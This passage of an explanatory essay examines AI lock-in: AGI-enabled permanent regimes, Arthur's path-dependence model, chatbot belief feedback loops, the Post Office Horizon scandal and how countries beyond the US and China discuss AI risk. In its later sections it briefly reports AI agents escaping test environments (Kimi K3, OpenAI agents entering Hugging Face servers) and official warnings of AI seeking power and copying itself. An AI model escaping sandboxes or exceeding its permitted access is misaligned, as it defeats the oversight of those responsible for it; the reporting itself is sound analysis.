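Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examine what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They start from the reasons why past regimes ended. Hitler's planned thousand-year empire lasted 12 years because it lost a war. Other regimes changed when a ruler died, when a new technology favoured different values, or when supporters rebelled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all of these causes, in three steps:

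- *Storing the values*. Rulers could preserve AI minds that give fairly clear judgements about new situations. Error correction and copies in many places would protect them from damage.
- *Keeping the institution loyal*. AI workers might drift away from the original values as they learn. For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, or take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different experience.
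- *Defeating rivals*. A power that already dominated the world's economy and armies could build loyal AI workers in far greater numbers than its opponents. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from arming.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and they give at least a 20% probability that one could last for a trillion. These claims are about feasibility and reveal little about how likely anyone is to build one. The three researchers are least sure about loyalty, because it requires solving alignment and because they can't rule out every source of drift. If nobody solves alignment, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge instead. They also think some stability could be useful, for example to protect basic human rights.

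### How ordinary choices become hard to reverse

Economists use the term *path dependence* for outcomes that depend on earlier choices as well as present conditions. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson used 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from horse-drawn coal carts at a few mines near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred a wider gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's, because trains have to fit the track and each new line therefore gains by matching its neighbours.

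An institution that adopts AI could become dependent in similar ways. A welfare agency that uses AI to decide claims might face five obstacles to changing course:

- *Procurement*. The agency has signed a ten-year contract with a penalty for leaving early.
- *Standards*. Hospitals and tax offices send it records in a format that only one supplier's system reads well.
- *Legal presumptions*. Courts assume that the system's decisions are correct unless the claimant can show otherwise.
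- *Lost skills*. The caseworkers who could decide a claim by hand have retired, and nobody has trained new ones.
- *Sunk costs*. The agency has already paid for the old system, so it compares the old system's running costs with the full price of a new one.

Sunk costs alone are a fairly weak cause of lock-in, because old equipment eventually wears out. Lock-in lasts longer when each user's choice affects what the next user should choose. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of this process and published its best-known version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

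In the model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between system A and system B. When nobody uses either system, half of the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a system's value, perhaps because more users mean better support and more trained staff. Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers who have already chosen each system. A buyer who naturally prefers B will still choose A if

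8 + 0.1*n*<sub>A</sub> > 10 + 0.1*n*<sub>B</sub>

which means that *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> must be greater than 20. With 81 adopters of A and 60 of B, for example, A is worth 16.1 to this buyer and B is worth 16. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow.

Since the two types of buyer arrive in random order, the lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game. One system takes over after a little more than 400 buyers on average, but nobody can predict which. A lead of only 10 already gives A about a three-in-four chance of winning. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the decisive lead equals the gap between a buyer's two valuations divided by the value that each adopter adds, which here is 2 / 0.1 = 20. If each adopter added only 0.01, the decisive lead would be 200. Rules that make systems compatible would therefore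 delay or prevent lock-in, because users of B would also benefit from A's popularity.

Half of the buyers in this example end up with a system they would not have chosen at the start, but neither system is best for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which buyers lose as a group. Suppose all buyers value A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B at 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer picks A, and so does every later buyer. Over 100 buyers, A provides a total of 1,495, whereas B would have provided 1,885.

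### What Arthur's model leaves out

Arthur's earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), lists several simplifications. It assumes that nobody owns the systems, so no supplier can cut prices or advertise. It also assumes that buyers can't wait to see which system wins, don't need to guess what later buyers will do, and never switch. Both systems can survive if the benefit of extra adopters eventually levels off.

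The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the missing features are the ones that prevent bad outcomes. A supplier who owned B and could see how good it would become would sell it cheaply at first. In the example above, the supplier would have to give the first buyer a discount worth 6, and the discount could shrink to nothing by the twenty-first buyer. The discounts would total 63, which the supplier could recover later by raising the price. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if an inferior system still survives, replacing it probably costs more than the switch is worth.

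Liebowitz and Margolis weakened the most famous example of a harmful lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had repeated a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard was 35% faster. They found that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited studies that put the advantage at 2% to 6%. Puffert points out in reply that buyers and suppliers often can't tell early on which system will turn out better. Even an efficient outcome can leave one company with all the profits.

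That second point matters more for AI. A government's only AI supplier may offer the best system available and still have too much influence over the government. Discounts can create dependence as easily as they prevent it, because a rich company can afford to lose money on its first hundred public contracts and a small rival can't. But AI that writes software cheaply could make switching cheaper by converting an agency's records or rebuilding its old programs. It would help less if the agency had signed a ten-year contract or the staff who used to do the work had retired.

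### When people and chatbots learn from each other

A society can also get stuck with a belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that chatbots could cause this through a feedback loop. Developers train a model on what people write and prefer, the model repeats popular beliefs to its users, and the users become more confident in them. Developers then train the next model on what those users write and prefer. Suppose many tenants tell a chatbot that rents will fall. The next version learns this belief from them and repeats it back. Each tenant takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects their own opinion.

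Qiu and colleagues describe the loop mathematically. One AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes their own imprecise measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*<sub>2</sub>. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

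(*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub> > 1

because the loop then amplifies early errors faster than new measurements can correct them. Otherwise the group finds the truth. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the group gets it right. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4 and the group gets it wrong. A chatbot with millions of users doesn't automatically pass the threshold, since people may give less weight to an opinion that comes from a large crowd. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people.

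The team then ran a simulation with 100 artificial users, all simulated by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The users held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an apparent expert, simulated by the same model, whose only information was what the users believed. On all four topics, the users converged near one end of the range of opinion. But no new evidence entered the simulation, and copies of one model may agree more easily than people do.

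Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on those most related to morality, politics or religion. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three model updates they could test. When they examined the most active 1% of users individually, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

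Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why diversity dropped after updates. What they measured also differs from what they fear, because someone can ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics without changing any moral belief. They suggest a better test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbot answers for randomly chosen users. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute helped pay for the study, which suggests that at least some people near the safety community work on lock-in that doesn't require superintelligence.

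### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office's Horizon system is a well-documented case of administrative software that people found very hard to challenge. It is conventional accounting software, so it is only an analogy for AI. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999, and every branch was using it by early 2002. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could report losses that had never happened.

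The Post Office held postmasters, who run branches under contract, liable for these losses. Between 2000 and 2013 it also used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters and their staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and many thousands were held responsible for losses that didn't exist. By 2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports the inquiry's finding that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves.

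A legal rule made the figures harder to dispute. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 law required anyone who relied on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this requirement. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If a defendant produces such evidence, the other side must prove that the computer worked.

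The Post Office's prosecutions relied on the presumption that computers work correctly, according to Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*. A postmaster with an unexplained shortfall had no access to Fujitsu's records of software errors, so could not use them to challenge it. The research project Probable Futures has argued that the burden of proof should move to prosecutors and software developers. It also wants prosecutors to acknowledge that errors in probabilistic systems, which include much of AI, can help to show a defendant's innocence.

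The rule is hard to replace because so many cases now depend on digital evidence. The UK government warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow trials. In January 2025 it asked for advice on a narrower change, covering evidence generated by software, including AI, but not text messages or photographs.

The errors eventually came to light. Postmasters had complained almost from the start, and in 2009 they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Members of Parliament took up their case, and about 555 claimants sued the Post Office. In December 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main arguments about Horizon. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The political and legal system could still correct itself, but it took about twenty years to establish in court that the software was unreliable.

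The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon made errors, while the organisation insisted that its data was always accurate. Better software would have produced fewer false losses, but an organisation that refused to admit mistakes could have done similar harm with another system. An AI system's errors could be harder to trace than Horizon's, but AI could also help a defendant's lawyers search millions of error records if a court made the supplier hand them over.

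The Post Office's dependence on the software outlasted the scandal. Fujitsu supplied new versions in 2010 and 2017, and the 2017 version was still in use in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (June 2026) reported that part of the contract to replace Horizon was still unsigned, six and a half years after the judgment, even though the system's faults were well known by then.

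### Power in the hands of a few firms or officials

When many institutions depend on the same supplier, the supplier gains power over all of them. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes a scenario called "Unchallengeable Monopoly", in which a company, AdvanTech, uses its early lead to crush competitors, then uses persuasive AI and its influence over the media to keep regulators away. The company needs customers who can't leave and a government that can't make it change, but not a superintelligence that obeys only its executives. The "Silicon blackmail" scenario described earlier is similar, except that the government refuses to give in.

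*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, considers both extreme wealth and abuse of office. Its author, writing personally and not for OpenAI or Harvard, doubts that a small class of AI owners could impoverish everyone else for long in a democracy. Voters of both American parties already dislike AI, and few politicians believe in completely free markets, so widespread economic pain would force the government to act.

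The author worries more about a government that escapes democratic control. If AI systems replaced tax officials and a president ordered them to harass political opponents, the essay argues, they might not refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about soldiers. The essay adds that surveillance laws weren't written with AI in mind, that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive, and that a few people may have access to much better models than everyone else.

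The essay argues that training AI systems to refuse to take part in a power grab isn't enough, because an AI working on a classified network may not know what its task is for, and because it would be undemocratic for companies to build systems that decide for themselves when to leak secrets. It argues instead for giving legislators, courts, journalists and citizens strong AI to monitor the government. An AI inspector could read every document and then have its memory erased, so officials could let it see files they would never show to a person.

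That proposal could also create dependence. If a parliament inspects the government using AI from the company that also runs the government's systems, that company's errors or dishonesty could affect both. Using separate suppliers would reduce the danger, but Arthur's model suggests that public bodies will tend to converge on one supplier unless someone deliberately keeps a second in business.

Measures against other AI risks could also concentrate power. According to the essay, restricting advanced models to trusted users may make it harder for terrorists to build weapons, but it also widens the gap in power between those users and everyone else. Someone who studies only misuse may overlook this second effect.

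Safety researchers have begun to study concentrated power, but much of the interest still goes to its dramatic forms. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post on lock-in, describes AI-enabled coups as highly neglected because the idea is new and has little empirical work behind it. It lists auditing AI systems for secret loyalties as one intervention. Such an audit would not have helped a postmaster, because Horizon had no secret loyalties to find.

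### Can reversible dependencies become permanent?

The main objection to giving ordinary lock-in a high priority is that people can usually undo it. Agencies can break contracts, parliaments can change legal presumptions, and workers can relearn skills. An arrangement that wastes money or treats people unjustly for twenty years does serious harm but isn't an existential risk. Martin reaches a similar conclusion about "decay", a broad category that includes failing infrastructure, inequality and the loss of shared truth. He rates it highly plausible but moderate or low in severity, because it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe unless dangerous weapons also spread.

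He acknowledges that his scores rest on intuition, but he had unusually good material. He had read the answers of researchers who chose "other scenarios" in the survey described earlier. Those answers included dangerous paths of development becoming locked in and the slow erosion of institutions, so some members of the community had thought of futures close to ordinary lock-in.

One reply to the objection is that several dependencies can be reversible individually but not together. Railways have replaced all the original equipment built for Stephenson's gauge, yet the gauge remains, because new wheels had to fit the old track and new track had to fit the old wheels. In the version of Arthur's model where everyone would be better off with B, suppose that 100 buyers already use A and each gets a value of 20. If they all switched to B together, each would get 34. But a buyer who switched alone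 would get only 4, so nobody has a reason to go first, even though everyone is free to switch.

Governments exist partly to solve such problems. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night. But the Swedish government didn't depend on left-hand traffic to plan the change. A state that wanted to leave its main AI supplier might need officials who could work without the system, and find that nobody had trained any. It could train them on past cases, but the records might be in a format that only the supplier's software could read. A court could order the supplier to convert them, but the court might use the same supplier to manage its own work. A determined government could overcome any one of these obstacles if the others were absent.

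The reply shows how reversing course could become very difficult, but not that it could become impossible. The state in this example could hire foreign experts or put up with two years of chaos. Ordinary lock-in would probably threaten humanity's long-term prospects only in combination with something else. The essay on Windows on Theory describes one possibility, a "hot mess" in which job losses, inequality, security incidents and international tension make one another worse until a war breaks out. Its author guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be in this way. Dependence on a few suppliers would leave governments with fewer ways to respond.

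Ordinary lock-in could also last until AGI makes it permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a regime needn't be perfectly stable at first. It could secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries, and there might never be a clear moment when its values became locked in. If so, the contracts and legal rules that governments adopt before AGI could determine who can begin that process. This makes ordinary lock-in relevant to existential risk, although AGI would still be what made it permanent.

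Governments could measure how far dependencies reinforce one another. A welfare agency could try to work without its AI supplier for a week and record which claims it failed to decide. If the tax office and the courts ran the same exercise in the same week, they would find out whether each had been relying on the others as its backup.

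## The case for studying futures outside the US-China race

In most countries, an AI supplier that the government couldn't leave would also be a foreign company, largely beyond the reach of local voters and courts. Scenario writers can leave such countries out in three ways:

- as *places*, where the same technology has different effects because wages, armies and courts differ;
- as *actors*, whose governments, companies or publics change the course of events;
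- as sources of *ideas* about what a good or terrible future would be.

A writer can correct one omission and leave others. For example, a story in which AI ruins Bangladesh's clothing industry includes the country but may still give its government no role.

*AI 2027* makes all three omissions. Besides the onlookers described earlier, it includes Russia, which tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and infiltrated the wrong places. Taiwan appears as a place for the two powers to position their forces. The hopeful ending depends on a deal between the United States and China's AI, and that deal settles the future for the more than six billion people who live in neither country.

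*AI 2040* is broader, because under its Plan A many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, according to the summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. But the AI Futures Project still attributes the ten-year delay to "decisive action" by the American and Chinese governments.

### Why the same AI could do more harm in poorer countries

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI that matches people at economically valuable work would affect more than 130 countries, not including China or Singapore. It describes six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, cultural subordination, and AI that escapes human control, which is the only one under which it mentions human extinction.

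The first economic danger is that poorer countries could lose exports. Many have grown by selling goods and services that take a lot of cheap labour. If AI can do telemarketing and IT support, companies in rich countries can end their contracts abroad and automate the work at home. Better robots could later let them do the same with manufacturing.

Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make in Germany and $6 to import, with $4 going to wages and $2 to shipping. If robots cut the German cost to $5, the foreign factory would have to cut its wage bill by a quarter to match that price. It could buy robots too, but it would then compete on the cost of machinery and electricity, and its cheap labour would no longer help.

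This also limits the usual remedy, which is to tax AI companies and support the workers they replace. A rich country can tax its own AI companies, but a country whose call centres have closed because of a data centre in Texas has no AI profits to tax. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, poverty disappears from 2029, but that would require somebody to send a great deal of money across borders. Abungu and colleagues expect the gains to go mainly to rich countries and China, which would leave poorer countries with even less bargaining power.

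The other dangers also depend on existing weaknesses. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state armed groups in 2017, so cheaper and more capable weapons would reach wars already under way. Weak state institutions would be less able to stop a ruler who used AI for repression. Abungu and colleagues give Myanmar as an earlier example of a technology that spread faster than a society could adapt. Internet access there rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to roughly 44% in 2020. This gave people information and work, but some used the new platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

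Abungu and colleagues show how these harms could happen but do not estimate how large they would be. An oil exporter and a clothing exporter would suffer differently, and cheap AI could bring medical advice to places with few doctors. As with gradual disempowerment, nobody has yet written a dated scenario of how this would happen.

### Countries that could change the outcome

Writers from a neglected region don't always treat it as an actor. In *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, African Futures, a programme at the South African security institute ISS, revisits its scenarios for Africa up to 2050 and acknowledges that it underestimated the pace of AI. In its worst case, World@War, successive conflicts spread until AI systems are fighting them. African incomes stagnate or fall, and by 2050 China's economy is 60% larger than America's, compared with 22% larger in the business-as-usual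 forecast.

The programme welcomes the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI, which it estimates at seven months. It argues by analogy with nuclear weapons, which a country used only while no other country had them. Arms control followed once the Soviet Union had caught up. *AI 2027* suggests instead that a narrow gap makes restraint harder. In its scenario, the American company OpenBrain refuses to stop because its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

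The right view depends on what governments expect to gain from being first. Nuclear parity discouraged an attack because neither side expected to survive retaliation. But a government that expects the first superintelligence to give it lasting dominance has good reason to hurry when the gap is seven months. The nuclear history also doesn't fit the analogy neatly, because the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

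ISS African Futures takes its fast timeline from a forecast that matches *AI 2027*, and it leaves the main decisions to Washington and Beijing. It also calls for an end to the release of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because terrorists could use them. Those models are among the few that an African government could run on its own computers without a foreign company's permission. The analysis shows what Africa stands to lose from the US-China rivalry but suggests little that African governments could do about it.

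European writers more often describe futures in which their region has a choice. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) write that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The researchers expect that, if nothing changes, Europe will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. They recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparedness, like Mario Draghi's on European competitiveness. Their core review covered about 300 works, all in English, so they could easily have missed what Europeans write for one another in other languages.

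Some European scenarios show what dependence might look like. *White flag festival*, a story by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, is set in 2029, after Europe has adopted American AI on a large scale. When politicians propose taxes to stop money flowing out, President Trump threatens to leave NATO. A new version of ChatGPT then puts humanoid robots to work in childcare, electricity demand surges, and the Dutch grid fails. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Kyosovska, Mizsei and colleagues, 2025) presents two futures for 2045, developed with 21 experts. One has global coordination, free markets and rapid automation. The other is fragmented, slower and led by governments, but puts people first. It is hard to imagine a divided world being the more humane one when AI development is described as a dangerous race. *Europe 2031* centers on Europe and rejects the idea that Europeans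 must become a "permanent underclass".

Other proposals call for coalitions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends that "bridge powers" build frontier AI together, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It warns that they must act before their dependence deepens. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* suggests Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as partners.

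India is buying chips and building its own infrastructure through a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks India should instead join forces with Brazil, South Korea and France, according to Dataquest's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*. Britain has a different kind of influence because its AI Security Institute tests models that other countries build. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

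The research organisation Forethought considers a future in which the United States has superintelligence and binds itself to respect other countries' sovereignty. Citizens of middle powers could be very rich and free, though their countries would lose economic weight. Forethought also gives the pessimistic view that this requires "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off". Other countries' independence would depend on a promise they couldn't enforce.

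The safety community therefore does study futures in which other countries are actors. But most of this work consists of policy proposals and concerns rich or very large countries. Smaller and poorer countries rarely make important decisions in it.

### How Chinese readers and officials discuss loss of control

China appears in nearly every scenario, usually as the reason America can't slow down. People in China also read these scenarios. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses 61 mainland sources on four Western texts, including *AI 2027*, which alone drew more than 20 articles and probably over a million readers. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels have already left the cliff, but 85% of the sources took no position for or against the texts.

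Many writers removed the parts about China. Only 60% of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned competition between the two countries, and one popular account published a timeline without any of the Chinese events. The original is freely available in China, so authors and editors probably made these cuts themselves, according to AI Frontiers. Readers who went to the original noticed what was missing, and many commenters on Zhihu objected to the scenario's hostile picture of China. A neutral summary also doesn't show that its writer agrees, so the study is better evidence of interest in the safety community's ideas than of support for them.

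Chinese officials described an AI takeover seven months before *AI 2027* came out. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, The Straits Times reports. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to be able to block improper behaviour and say that users should keep the final decision. That July, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

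In November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. This is close to the safety community's standard story, but it takes up only one sentence of a long essay. Far more space goes to slow and fragmented regulation, American export controls and the exclusion of developing countries. The essay supports the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and proposes that rival countries start with less sensitive projects, such as disaster relief. It ends by comparing AI to a fine horse that people must learn to ride, which presents the danger as handling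 AI badly and does not involve a race.

An earlier article on the journal's website shows how official writers can accept the danger and reject the remedy. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), discusses OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test in July and entered the servers of the company Hugging Face. Zhong explains the incident with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paper clips, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control. But Zhong rules out halting AI, and blames the incident partly on America's market-led approach. Beijing has called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

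Others in China are more cautious. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a commentator from the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry". A realistic scenario would therefore need several characters from China who disagree, including some who want to slow down for their own reasons. It should also allow that public warnings may be partly diplomacy, since a government can call for human control while its companies hurry to catch up.

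### What else could count as a catastrophe

The safety community mainly fears extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People elsewhere fear other outcomes, some of which could happen even if humanity as a whole did very well.

For the Chinese state, one such disaster has already happened. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* cites a *People's Daily* editorial that traced China's historical weakness to its neglect of new technology, a mistake that Beijing doesn't want to repeat. Seen this way, a long pause could itself be a catastrophe. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reports that the security minister, Chen Yixin, has also warned that AI could endanger Party rule and political stability. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable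 from its aim of keeping the Party in control. The prospect of losing power could decide whether China's leaders accept a treaty, even though the end of Party rule isn't an existential risk and many Chinese people might welcome it.

Qing Yuan warns of a "new historical injustice", in which developing countries miss the benefits of AI and have no say in its rules. The essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It also claims that Western countries start from the individual, while developing countries balance individual and public interests and care more about fair development. This claim is the Chinese government's account of what over a hundred other countries think, and it suits a government that wants to lead them. The worry about injustice doesn't depend on that account, since Abungu and colleagues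 reach a similar conclusion from a different political position.

In Ubuntu, a family of ethical ideas from southern Africa, people become fully human through their relationships with others. Suppose AI took over teaching children, settling quarrels and sitting with the dying in a town where everyone was healthy, well paid and free to choose. Everyone's preferences would be met, but the neighbours would no longer need one another. An Ubuntu thinker could see that as a disaster even if every citizen still had a vote. The safety community's definition might not count it as one unless "potential" includes relationships as well as knowledge, wealth and freedom.

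Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai question the idea of alignment. They describe a shift from one-way alignment, in which people impose values on a machine, to a two-way contract. When values conflict, the system uses a logic with more options than true and false to suspend the question, and people settle it by discussion. The researchers hope for a "symbiotic society of humans and machines". A perfectly obedient AI could fall short of this, because obedience doesn't settle what people and machines owe each other. The proposal has a gap, since a power-seeking system could decline to suspend any question.

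*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, collects essays on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. Cultural differences also affect the methods used earlier to interpret scenarios. Tang, a futures researcher in Taipei, found that the "myth" level of causal layered analysis translates badly into Chinese, where the usual words mean stories about gods or confused thinking. When Tang showed a list of Inayatullah's myths to five Taiwanese friends, four saw no connection with the word for stories about gods. Tang suggests "core belief" and "heroic myth" instead. The sample is very small, but the exercise shows how an analyst could mistake a translation problem for the absence of a belief.

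Different stories could also suggest different plots for AI scenarios. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes a mural in a Beijing underground station of the archer Hou Yi, who in legend shoots down nine of the ten suns scorching the earth and leaves one to give light. A scenario based on that legend would be about how much of a useful power to keep, a question that the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice and the treacherous courtier don't raise.

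### Is the shared outlook Western?

Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared the national AI policies of China, the United States, France and Germany. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that all four present AI as an unavoidable and disruptive force that calls for leadership. The countries differed in the culture, politics and economy they imagined around it. The comparison is evidence against treating the belief that advanced AI is inevitable as a Western one, as critics sometimes do. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe how such visions reinforce themselves, because governments that have invested in a promised future need it to arrive.

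Three of the four countries are Western, so the comparison can't show that the belief in AI's inevitability is universal. All four also had large AI ambitions, and any government that asks its parliament for money to develop AI will probably describe it as unstoppable. A better comparison would be with countries that mainly buy AI, because their ministries have less reason to promise a revolution. If their documents also treated AI as inevitable, the explanation would have to be broader than national ambition.

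Public opinion on AI differs more between the US and China than official strategy does. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites survey results in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents, but less than 45% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. International surveys by the polling company Ipsos have found a similar split, with people in much of Asia more excited about AI and people in English-speaking countries more nervous.

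These figures are hard to interpret. Asterisk argues that among people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same. Someone who rushes to learn AI tools may be enthusiastic or terrified of losing their job. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* adds that the government wants AI to reach 90% of society by 2030 and may be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and workers can't form independent unions. High approval under these conditions is weak evidence that the public would stay calm if AI began to replace workers quickly.

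The critics' claim is therefore too broad. Governments in different cultures believe that AI is coming and that they must lead. Cultures differ more in what governments and citizens hope to gain from AI and what they are afraid to lose. Scenario writers can learn about these hopes and fears only by reading and asking people outside their own circle.

### Does it matter that two countries have most of the chips?

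The best argument for the usual focus is that the United States and China have most of the computing power and the strongest models. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, companies in those countries will probably build it, and their governments are the ones that could stop them. A researcher with only one year might reasonably study those two governments first. Some people outside both countries agree. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian exercise, covers war between AI superpowers, global tyranny and rogue superintelligence, much like its American counterparts.

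But the hardware depends on other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Still, Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main sources of leverage give it only limited influence.

Cheap electricity helps some other countries attract data centres. Zhou Li's overview of AI development and governance, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), cites a forecast that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 26% more than in 2025. In April, OpenAI paused a large project in north-east England because industrial power there cost about four times as much as in the United States or Finland, and a grid connection could take three to eight years. The Dutch company Nebius is building a centre for up to 60,000 AI chips in southern Finland, which has cheap, clean power and cold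 air. Texas and energy-rich regions of China also attract data centres, so the search for cheap power only partly spreads computing power beyond the United States and China.

Adoption is even less concentrated. Zhou points out that leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which lets universities and businesses anywhere run them on their own servers. European countries are adopting some of these models to depend less on American suppliers. Through such choices, countries that train no frontier models still affect whose rules and languages the software fits.

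The concentration of computing power may also matter less over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a dangerous system takes 40% of the world's present AI computing power and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After three years it would take 5%, which is Europe's current share. A treaty between two governments could therefore be enough at first and then fail. The Straits Times also lists a report that Singapore is considering an invitation to join a China-led AI body, so countries are already deciding whose institutions to join.

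### An illustration of a neglected future

The following story combines several of these premises. It is an illustration with no probability attached, and its country and treaty are fictional.

- **2027.** An African country with large hydroelectric dams loses half of its foreign call-centre contracts in eighteen months, as customers in America and Europe automate the work.
- **2028.** The government is short of tax revenue and starts running a free Chinese model in its schools, courts and tax office. Foreign companies build data centres near the dams. Several neighbours follow, and together they adapt the model to the region's languages.
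- **2030.** The United States and China sign a treaty that limits large training runs. To keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, it also ends the release of open-weight models. No African government takes part in the talks. The region's ministries are left with a model that its developer may no longer update, and hackers keep finding new flaws in it.
- **2031.** The treaty's inspectors ask to enter the data centres near the dams. The region's governments agree to bargain together, and demand security updates and a vote on future rules in return.

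In one ending, the two powers offer each government a separate deal. Some governments accept an American supplier and others a Chinese one, and the region's shared language project collapses. One country signs nothing, and a company moves a secret training run there. In the other ending, the powers accept the joint demand. The inspectors can then check nearly all the world's large data centres, and the region keeps a model that its own engineers can examine and repair.

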